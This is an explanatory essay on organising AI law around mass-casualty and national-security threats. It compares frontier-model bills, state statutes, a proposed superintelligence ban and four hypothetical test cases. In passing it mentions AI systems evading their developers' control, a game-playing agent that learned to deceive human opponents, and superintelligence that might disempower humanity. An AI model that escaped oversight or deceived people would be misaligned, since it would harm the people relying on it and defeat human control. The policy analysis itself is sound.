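# Whether AI regulation should be organised around threats to human life and national security

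## What an organising concern does in a law

AI regulation consists of the statutes, executive orders and agency rules that govern how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150 of them, according to a count cited in *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills have little in common beyond the technology. Some deal with faked videos of election candidates, others with hiring software that discriminates or systems that escape their makers' control. *Mapping AI Policy* sorts the harms into six groups (disinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm) and warns that their variety can overwhelm lawmakers who have no clear goal.

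Very few people who favour AI law want it to deal only with present harms or only with catastrophes. Kolt (2024) holds that policymakers should attend to both present problems, such as unfair lending algorithms, and rare, society-wide disasters. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, go further, arguing that each kind of risk strengthens the case for regulating the other. Salib (2025) is an exception. He describes himself as sceptical of AI regulation in general, but wants targeted laws against disasters that could kill hundreds, thousands or millions of people.

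Drafters have to build a statute around some harm, which becomes the law's organising concern. It determines what the law covers, what triggers it, which regulator enforces it and what penalties or other remedies apply, and it takes priority when the law's aims conflict. The dispute is mostly about whether threats to human life and national security should have this role, which is a separate question from whether they matter.

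### Five things the choice settles

Two American texts show how much an organising concern affects a law. Colorado's AI Act, enacted in May 2024, is organised around bias, while the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that had not become law by September 2026, is organised around catastrophe.

A law's organising concern affects which developers it covers. Colorado's act applies to developers of "high-risk" decision systems, which can include a modest-sized firm that sells a résumé filter. The federal bill applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 computing operations in training, far more than the résumé-filter firm would buy.

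The triggers differ just as much. In Colorado, the prospect of algorithmic discrimination triggers duties to take reasonable care, run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. In the federal bill, duties are triggered by catastrophic risk, roughly a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Counsel Stack's published text of California's frontier statute has the same figures.

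A law's organising concern also affects what expertise its enforcers need. The federal bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose staff would need to understand model training and how to protect model weights (the numerical parameters in a trained model). Enforcing a law about unfair lending requires people who can read loan files. It would be odd to give either office the other's job, and an agency set up for one kind of problem will tend to look for problems of that kind.

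The organising concern also shapes a law's remedies. Under the federal bill, the attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. These remedies are meant to stop a developer, whereas the people whose photographs the facial recognition company Clearview AI had scraped from the internet wanted redress. They sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law and similar statutes, and Curl and Rozenshtein put the settlement at $50 million.

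Finally, the organising concern settles conflicts, including those between laws. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It would leave in place the states' generally applicable laws, their rules for those who deploy and use AI, and their laws protecting minors.

The common label "risk-based" does not settle which harms a law is organised around. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), the bill's lead sponsor, calls the FRONTIER Act a "risk-based framework", and the European Union describes its AI Act in the same way. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, distinguish two uses of risk in a law. Risk can be what the law exists to reduce, or it can determine how heavy a burden the law imposes. The EU Act uses risk in the second way, and the harms it considers include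 damage to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. Someone still has to decide which harms to consider. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, says that any such regime must decide, among other things, to whom a risk exists and how much of it is tolerable, and argues that the answers carry judgements about whose interests count.

### Strict priority, weighted priority and order of attention

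To say that one concern "comes first" can mean three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

In the strongest sense, an organising concern has strict priority, so no amount of any other good can justify a loss in the favoured one. Philosophers call this lexical ordering, by analogy with alphabetical order. Whitfield's *The Priority of Liberty* quotes John Rawls's definition, in which a principle comes into play only when those before it "are either fully met or do not apply". Statutes of this kind are rare, but they exist. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Endangered Species Act barred a federal agency from completing a dam already well under way, because Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". Congress exempted the dam the following year.

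Strict priority is also hard to apply to risk. Suppose a law puts preventing catastrophe above every other aim. If any chance of catastrophe is enough to block a release, developers can release nothing, since no model has a chance of exactly zero. If only certainty is enough, the rule never applies. With a cut-off in between, say 1%, the result depends on whether officials assess releases separately or together. Two models with a 0.6% chance each would pass separately but fail together, because the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe is about 1.2% (if the two are independent). Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends strict priorities against this sort of objection, partly by setting aside risks below some minimal size. A regulator would still have to choose that size and decide which releases to assess together.

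Under weighted priority, the favoured harm counts for more, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh it. Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies to AI, is one example. It supports action against the worst outcomes even where nobody can assign them a probability, but under it governments should still choose the methods that minimise costs. Rights can also have this kind of priority. Gasiola and colleagues find no presumption in the EU AI Act that fundamental rights outweigh everything else. For example, the Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

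The FRONTIER Act gives catastrophe less priority than its title suggests. A developer reaches an "acceptable" level of mitigation when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, with no extra weight for lives. The test still prioritises catastrophe because it counts no other harm against the benefits. A model's discriminatory outputs, for example, would not affect the result, however discriminatory they were.

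In the weakest sense, an organising concern is the one legislators address first. A legislature that passes a frontier-model law this year and a bias law next year has set a schedule without ranking the two concerns. Tokson and colleagues mostly mean this sense when they say that the hard step is getting AI risk onto the agenda at all. Someone can accept that legislators should address catastrophe next and still reject it as the frame for all AI law.

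### Scales of death, and the security of the state

"Threats to human life" covers events whose death tolls differ by a factor of billions. The smallest are individual deaths, which criminal law, negligence claims and product liability already handle case by case. Mass-casualty events, such as the release of a pathogen or an attack on a hospital network, are larger. The largest is human extinction, the core case of existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

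Recent American drafts target harms between individual deaths and human extinction. The 50-casualty threshold leaves individual deaths to other law, and there is no separate tier for extinction, so 51 deaths and eight billion would trigger the same duties. Which law people find adequate depends a good deal on the scale of harm they have in mind, and those whose main fear is extinction tend to want something much stronger than a duty to publish a safety framework. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards misaligned superintelligence as a threat to everyone alive, and finds in it a call for a coordinated international response that would halt AI development or strictly control it.

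National security is a separate concern. It means protecting a state, its people and its critical systems against hostile or large-scale threats, as the executive and the courts apply the term. Often the same measure serves both the state and the public. Restricting access to a model that can design pathogens, for example, benefits everyone. But the interests of the state and the public can diverge, as they did in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled them for every customer to comply. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, notes that allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. An order made in the name of American security therefore took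 a defensive tool away from people in friendly countries.

The two aims can also conflict at home. A presidential memorandum of the same month, NSPM-11, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A safety regulator would want to keep the power to disable such a system in reserve. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

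### The approaches on offer

A catastrophe-centred approach makes the risk of mass death or comparable damage the trigger for the law's duties and powers. The FRONTIER Act and California's frontier statute are examples.

A security-centred approach bases AI law on the state's powers to defend itself, such as export control. The law then typically governs who may have access to a capability.

A rights-based approach starts from individuals' legal rights and gives affected people protections and remedies. Colorado's act leans this way, and so does much of the EU's. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace the EU act's rights-based approach partly to scholars who study present harms such as surveillance and racial bias.

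Under a sector-based approach, each field's existing agencies and laws govern the use of AI in that field. The medical regulator oversees diagnostic software and the banking supervisor oversees credit models, so a general AI statute may be unnecessary.

A layered approach has separate parts for separate harms and no single organising concern. Tokson and colleagues' programme is close to this. It combines oversight of models at every stage from design to deployment with rules for particular applications.

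### Four test cases

Hypothetical cases show where these definitions bite.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a depressed user to kill himself, and he does. One death is far below the catastrophe threshold, and no state's security is at stake. The EU Act would prohibit the system if it exploited a vulnerability such as age or disability in a way that caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Sector regulation depends on the product. A medical regulator may have authority over a therapy app, but a general companion bot can fall outside any agency's authority, leaving the family with only an ordinary lawsuit.

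The next case is a hospital triage tool that underrates the symptoms of one ethnic group, causing several hundred avoidable deaths over six years. The total is many times the bill's 50-death threshold, but the bill counts deaths from a single incident, and these happen one patient at a time. The tool is probably not a frontier model either, and misjudging a patient is not among the bill's listed routes to catastrophe, which are help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and escape from control. This case belongs with health regulators and anti-discrimination law.

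The third case is a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage and kills nobody. It qualifies as a catastrophe under the bill if a frontier model materially contributed to it in one of the listed ways and the loss is of property, which excludes a fall in the victims' share prices. The attack is plainly a security matter as well. Rights-based law would barely apply, except perhaps where the attackers exposed personal data, and a sector regulator would act only for its own industry.

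In the last case, a foreign state steals a frontier model's weights and, so far, does nothing with them. Security-centred law is designed for such cases. The FRONTIER Act covers the theft too, because unauthorised access to weights is a "critical safety incident" that the developer must report even if no harm has followed. It is hard to name an individual whose rights the theft has violated, and no sector agency is obviously responsible for it.

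| Case | Catastrophe-centred | Security-centred | Rights-based | Sector-based | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encourages one suicide | No | No | Yes, if it exploited a vulnerability | Depends on the product | Yes |
| Biased triage tool, hundreds of deaths over years | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack, $2 billion of damage, no deaths | Yes, by a listed route | Yes | Barely | Only within an industry | Yes |
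| Foreign state steals model weights | Yes, as a reportable incident | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The first column is awkward for anyone who defends the catastrophe-centred approach as the one that puts human life first, because it catches both cases in which nobody dies and misses both in which people do. That result partly reflects the choice of cases. An engineered pandemic would have reversed the impression, and a law that waits for identifiable victims would act too late in that case. The last column is suspect for a different reason. A layered law catches everything because its definition lets drafters add a part for whatever is missing, and the table doesn't show the burdens of the extra parts or what happens when they conflict.

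### How the question reached Washington

In May 2023 leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that November Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The first American state laws on frontier models came in 2025, in California in September and in New York in December. Federal policy was then moving the other way. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) recounts that the White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that aimed largely to give companies free rein. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. The White House drafted an order on voluntary testing but dropped it on 21 May, hours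 before the signing, after objections from Silicon Valley (Lee, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, 2026). President Trump signed a version on 2 June. It asks developers for up to 30 days' early access to models whose cyber capability meets a threshold on a classified benchmark, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). NSPM-11 followed on 5 June and the order against Anthropic's models on 12 June. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it was still in committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page.

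## The case for putting mass loss of life first

Lawyers, AI researchers and members of Congress have each supplied parts of the argument for a law centred on mass death. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Some AI systems could kill very many people, or everyone, through misuse or through loss of control, in which a system acts outside its developer's or user's control and nobody can readily stop it.
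2. Nobody can repair harm on that scale afterwards, so courts and compensation come too late.
3. Developers do not bear the full cost of such a disaster, so they spend too little on preventing it.
4. Other AI harms already have laws and agencies, while this one has few.
5. Governments need years to build the expertise to regulate it, so they must start before the danger is certain.

People who accept these premises conclude that legislatures should soon pass a law dedicated to this danger. They disagree about what it should contain, and their proposals range from a duty to publish safety plans to a ban backed by prison sentences.

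### Killing on a large scale

Kolt makes the legal case in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. The title borrows Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt expects AI to produce such events partly because new abilities can appear without warning. One model went from failing logic and maths questions to near-perfect accuracy after its developers simply trained it for longer. Developers also find only the abilities they test for, so they can miss a dangerous one. Some of the disasters Kolt describes have mundane origins. Someone could use a drug-discovery tool to design chemical weapons, or a system told to save energy at water treatment plants could cut off their power.

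Some people in the industry fear that AI could cause human extinction. TheWrap reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, but he worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might emerge once AI systems improve their own successors.

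Critics reply that a danger this remote and contested is a poor basis for law. No AI system has killed people on this scale, and nobody can check Hubinger's figure against past cases. Critics also argue that if legislators may restrict an industry because some of its staff can imagine it ending the world, they could restrict almost anything.

One precautionary answer is that officials should not wait for proof of a disaster that would leave them no chance to act on it. Kolt observes that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that look improbable or are hard to quantify, and he would give worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analyses of AI rules. But delay has worst cases too, since a pause on AI might hold back a drug that would have stopped the next pandemic. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House who wants such a pause, also hopes for "medical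 breakthroughs" from AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The cost-benefit answer gives worst cases no special weight. Salib's main defence of New York's RAISE Act, as the bill stood in June 2025, is that it would cost little. The bill covered only developers that spent at least $100 million on training. They had to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that would kill over 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage, but they could choose the precautions themselves, and private parties could not sue them. A company with a nine-figure computing budget can afford to write a plan, so even a small chance of averting a disaster would justify the expense. This reasoning is hard to fault for a cheap law but much weaker for an expensive one, whose supporters have to show that the danger is fairly likely.

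### Harm that comes too late for the courts

Much of the law on dangerous products works after harm has occurred. People sue and win damages or a settlement, and other firms change what they do. TheWrap reported that Meta settled a child-safety case in August 2026 for up to $17 billion, enough to make other companies pay attention. Nobody could bring such a case after human extinction, and compensation after an engineered pandemic would reach only the survivors.

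Every death is irreparable, so if irreparable harm justifies a special law, one suicide after a conversation with a chatbot qualifies as much as a pandemic does. A better argument for putting mass loss of life first is that some disasters would leave society unable to learn from them. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators then changed the rules. That method works only if society survives each failure in a fit state to correct it, so it cannot work for extinction. It can work for an accident that kills 60 people, terrible as those deaths would be, and the FRONTIER Act counts such an accident as a catastrophe. The argument is therefore strongest for harms far larger than the threshold American drafters have used.

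### Costs that developers do not pay

The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful, but only about damages it has the assets to pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can lose no more than its $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. It would therefore have no financial reason to buy a $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would be well worth the price to society.

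Kolt adds that leading laboratories have to outpace one another whatever the social consequences, and he reports that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concern safety. Coxon described the same competitive pressure inside Anthropic. He said its staff understand the stakes but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly.

Company directors have a personal reason to prevent extinction, since they would die along with everyone else, but voluntary restraint varies from company to company. Anthropic chose to keep Mythos from general release. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) cites xAI as a contrasting case, because its founder, Elon Musk, often warns of existential risk, yet its published safety framework describes the company's practices only in cursory terms. Requiring developers to buy insurance, and leaving the rest to insurers,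 would help with the problem of unpaid damages in a disaster costing a few billion dollars. The problem would remain in one costing trillions, because an insurer, like a developer, can lose only what it owns.

The lightest laws do not close this gap either. The RAISE bill's maximum penalty was $30 million, far less than the price of the safeguard in the example. If such laws work, they do so by exposing careless companies to public and official scrutiny.

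### How neglected the danger still is

Kolt surveyed European and American proposals and found gaps in their coverage of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, the misuse of AI as it spreads, and damage to whole institutions. In June 2025, Salib wrote that the United States still had no state or federal law aimed at catastrophic AI risk.

Both descriptions are out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that the final EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier-model laws. The other half of the premise is also doubtful, because there may be no agency to deal with some everyday harms, such as that of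 the companion chatbot in the first test case.

Bullock replies that the state laws are weak. A company can comply with California's law by publishing documents that meet the formal requirements but contain little information, as he thinks xAI has done. Illinois requires outside audits, but its act doesn't explicitly give any agency the power to write detailed rules for those audits, and the companies being audited pay the auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete to give their customers the least trouble. New York's Department of Financial Services has some rule-making power, but he doubts that a state financial agency can closely supervise software companies in California. His complaint is mostly about enforcement, so it is narrower than Salib's.

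### Building a regulator before the danger is certain

Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, also argues from state capacity, a government's practical ability to do what its laws require. AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. The government may then have to intervene heavily, and only the federal government has the resources and constitutional standing to do so. It cannot acquire the necessary expertise in days or even months, so it should start building it now.

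This argument rests only on the possibility of danger, so it appeals to people who distrust forecasts. A recent case also supports it. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, Bullock writes, officials had apparently been taken by surprise. He says they improvised with export-control powers that Congress had not designed for frontier AI, and that the company got no due process. He would prefer a standing body with trained staff. A discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated before introducing the FRONTIER Act would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, $100 million a year. It would also have let the center license auditors and set minimum standards for their work.

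An early law may regulate the wrong things. Schuett and colleagues accept that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators know less than developers. They would therefore begin with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and outside parties would closely watch how developers apply these principles, and officials would write more specific rules as they learn. Schuett and colleagues admit that broad principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce.

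Passing a statute does not produce a competent agency. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety and might not make the new duties a priority. He answers that the legal powers would at least exist once there was the political will to use them. But here he retreats from the original argument, because staff gain no training from powers that nobody uses.

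### From published plans to a ban

Salib and Bullock want the lightest laws. Bullock calls California's light regulation a good thing, but he would add federal rules on the quality of safety documents, licensed auditors, a clear penalty for developers who ignore an auditor's findings, and protection for employees who report serious dangers that aren't illegal.

Some proposals go further and would make testing compulsory. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems. According to LegisTrack's summary, developers would have to take part and hand over internal material such as code and training data. Congress Docket gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations, the same as the FRONTIER Act's. Hawley's bill is meant to anticipate loss of control and attacks on critical infrastructure,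 but also a significant erosion of civil liberties, so even it is not purely about mass death. Some proposals would let officials stop a model as well as test it. The FRONTIER Act includes a power of suspension, and Bullock reports that senior Trump administration officials had considered requiring a licence before release, as with drug approval.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in the Senate on 23 September. Casar introduced the House version the next day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

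The bill's definition of superintelligence changed in the three weeks between its announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios reports that the company's president thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. The first definition might therefore have banned a model that OpenAI was already releasing. The bill as introduced covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

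The pause would reach much further than the ban. It would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Because a government needs years to build expertise, the pause would make development wait for the regulator. However, an administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty.

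After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order them to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

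The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call's summary, include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The inclusion of deception is awkward because a literal reading of the ban would cover an AI agent, mentioned by Kolt, that learned to deceive its human opponents at the strategy game Diplomacy.

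Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Someone with that forecast has reason to accept almost any economic cost to avoid it. Someone who thinks the danger is real but unlikely can support Salib's law, which would cost little, and still oppose a pause that would stop a whole industry. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

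The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposed the bill. It argued that China would carry on, so the United States would lose its lead and the underlying risks would remain. The sponsors answer that the United States should seek international agreements, and the bill would make that American policy. Even without an agreement, a pause might gain some time. President Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, an American halt would delay the most advanced systems by roughly the length of that lead, though the United States would give up the lead.

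A ban need not be permanent. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a call, backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. A conditional ban fits the five premises better than a permanent one, because they concern a danger that nobody yet knows how to control and don't justify keeping a ban once someone does.

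### A dedicated law without first place

Someone can accept all five premises and still deny that the resulting law should outrank others. Suppose a safety regulator wants developers to store every user's conversations and scan them for signs of weapons research, but privacy law forbids it. The premises show that the danger is serious and that a regulator should exist, but not how much privacy people should give up to reduce the danger slightly. That depends on how important privacy is compared with the reduction in danger, which neglect does not determine either. Neglect gives legislators a reason to address this danger next, but that reason weakens with each law they pass.

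Defenders of strict priority could add that preventing extinction has to come first because extinction would end every other right and good. But death ends every good for the person who dies, and people still accept a small risk of it when they drive to see their friends. A society can also reasonably accept a small risk for things that make life worth having, although it should be far more careful when the risk falls on everyone, including people who never agreed to it. An argument about extinction also does not justify a statute's threshold of 50 casualties. A right to life would not justify it either, because that right also protects people who die one at a time.

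Two of the argument's main proponents do not go as far as putting mass loss of life first. Kolt wants AI governance to prevent large-scale harm "among other things", and the black swans he describes include political polarisation and entrenched inequality, which a death count would miss. He also recommends a portfolio of varied regulatory strategies, so they don't all fail together. Bullock judged the Obernolte and Trahan draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. For three years, it would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate AI development. His main objection was that this would block future state laws as the technology's risks grew, but he also expected it to void existing protections, such as a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

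## How catastrophic risk is written into statute

The first serious American attempt to write this argument into law was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, pay for yearly outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A court could therefore have ruled that a developer's precautions were too weak, even if the company had documented them well.

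Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that leaving it out could give the public false confidence. He also objected that the bill would have held large models to strict standards even in their most basic uses, whether or not anyone relied on them for critical decisions. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked a group of experts to advise on a better approach.

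### The state laws that followed

Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. It kept SB 1047's 10^26 threshold but dropped the duty of reasonable care. Since January 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out their procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't require an outside audit, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first serious violation involving a model with $100 million of training compute could have carried a $10 million penalty.

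SB 53 also supplied the definition that later drafters copied. In Counsel Stack's text, the risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage must be "foreseeable and material", and it must come from a single incident in which the model takes one of three routes:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
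- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. It sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as "material".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it closer to California's law. It applies from 1 January 2027. The version that Salib defended covered developers based on how much they spent on training and carried a maximum penalty of $30 million. The final act's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the maximum penalty is $3 million. Its deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, which is stricter than California's.

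Illinois's SB 315, which passed in 2026, requires outside audits. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress base a federal law on the three state statutes, which it said shared common requirements. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, counts the state laws among several existing schemes that don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so merging them would itself be a large drafting project.

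| Law or bill | Coverage | Main duties | Outside audit | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Reasonable care, safety protocol, shutdown capability, incident reports within 72 hours | Yearly | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53, California (in force 2026) | Models above 10^26 operations, with a framework duty above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
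| RAISE Act, New York (in force 2027) | Main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act, federal (not enacted) | Models above 10^26 operations, with three tiers of developer | Published framework, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours | Yearly, plus a licensed assessor for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaching an emergency order |

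A failed Utah bill suggests that this template can also cover child protection. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, which used the 10^26 threshold and would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan. Those developers would also have had to publish a child protection plan if their chatbots had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably access them. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

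### The federal bill and whom it covers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the fullest version of the template so far. Its sponsors have published only the text introduced on 23 July 2026. Lori Trahan issued a summary of a revised bill on 19 November and said the full text would follow, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which reports that the revision would let more protective state laws survive. The July bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its wording may well change. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier developers, and later drafts will probably borrow from the July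 bill.

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives applies to "foundation models", which are models with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. A foundation model becomes a frontier model once its training compute passes the threshold, and later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. (The printed bill gives the threshold as "10✖26", which is literally 260 operations. The sponsors' summary makes clear that they meant 10^26.)

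Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Each tier has its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

A developer has to meet both tests to move up a tier, which leaves a gap. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and spent it all on research, but has hardly any customers, stays in the bottom tier. It doesn't need a framework or an auditor. If it never releases its model, it doesn't have to publish a report on it, although it must still report critical safety incidents. People who worry about loss of control have particular reason to want oversight of such a laboratory, because it could build a very capable system without selling anything.

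### Three routes and a single incident

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk follows California's closely, with the same casualty and damage figures and the same condition that the harm must come from a single incident. On weapons, California's definition covers only "expert-level" help from a model, while the bill's covers any assistance that is not publicly available. The bill also adds cyber weapons to the list.

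That condition excludes the hospital triage tool in the second test case from the bill, but it does not exclude a harm just because it unfolds slowly. If a terrorist group used a model's help to release a pathogen, and people went on dying for three years, all the deaths would still come from one release. The condition excludes deaths that happen separately, even when they have a common cause. Suppose a companion chatbot has a fault that makes it encourage despairing users to kill themselves, and 200 of them do so in a year. Each death follows from its own conversation, so the deaths would probably not be counted together. The bill's routes would also be an obstacle, since encouraging a suicide is not usually murder.

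The condition has a sensible reason. Among 500 million users of any product, tens of thousands will die by suicide in an ordinary year whatever the product does. A threshold of 50 deaths a year would therefore put every popular chatbot under suspicion, and investigators would have to work out case by case which deaths it had helped to cause. But drug regulators already do this kind of work. They collect reports of harm from separate patients and can withdraw a medicine when a pattern emerges. Congress could require similar counting for AI, though the work would suit a health or consumer agency better than an office of weapons and security specialists.

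The bill also doesn't define "single incident". If an AI agent stole $1,000 from each of two million bank accounts in one weekend, that could count as one theft of $2 billion or as two million small thefts, and only the first would be a catastrophe under the bill. A court would probably treat it as one theft if a single instruction had started the whole campaign, but the question would be harder if several copies of the agent had acted on their own over six months.

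### What a developer would have to do

When a company in the top tier is about to release a new model, it will already have published a framework that gives its risk thresholds and explains how it tests models against them, protects their weights and decides whether to deploy them. On or before the release date, it must publish a report on the model, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a complete copy. Normally every three months, it must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

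The company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The federal bill covers a wider list of incidents than California's SB 53, since it includes stolen weights and loss of control even when they don't lead to death or bodily injury.

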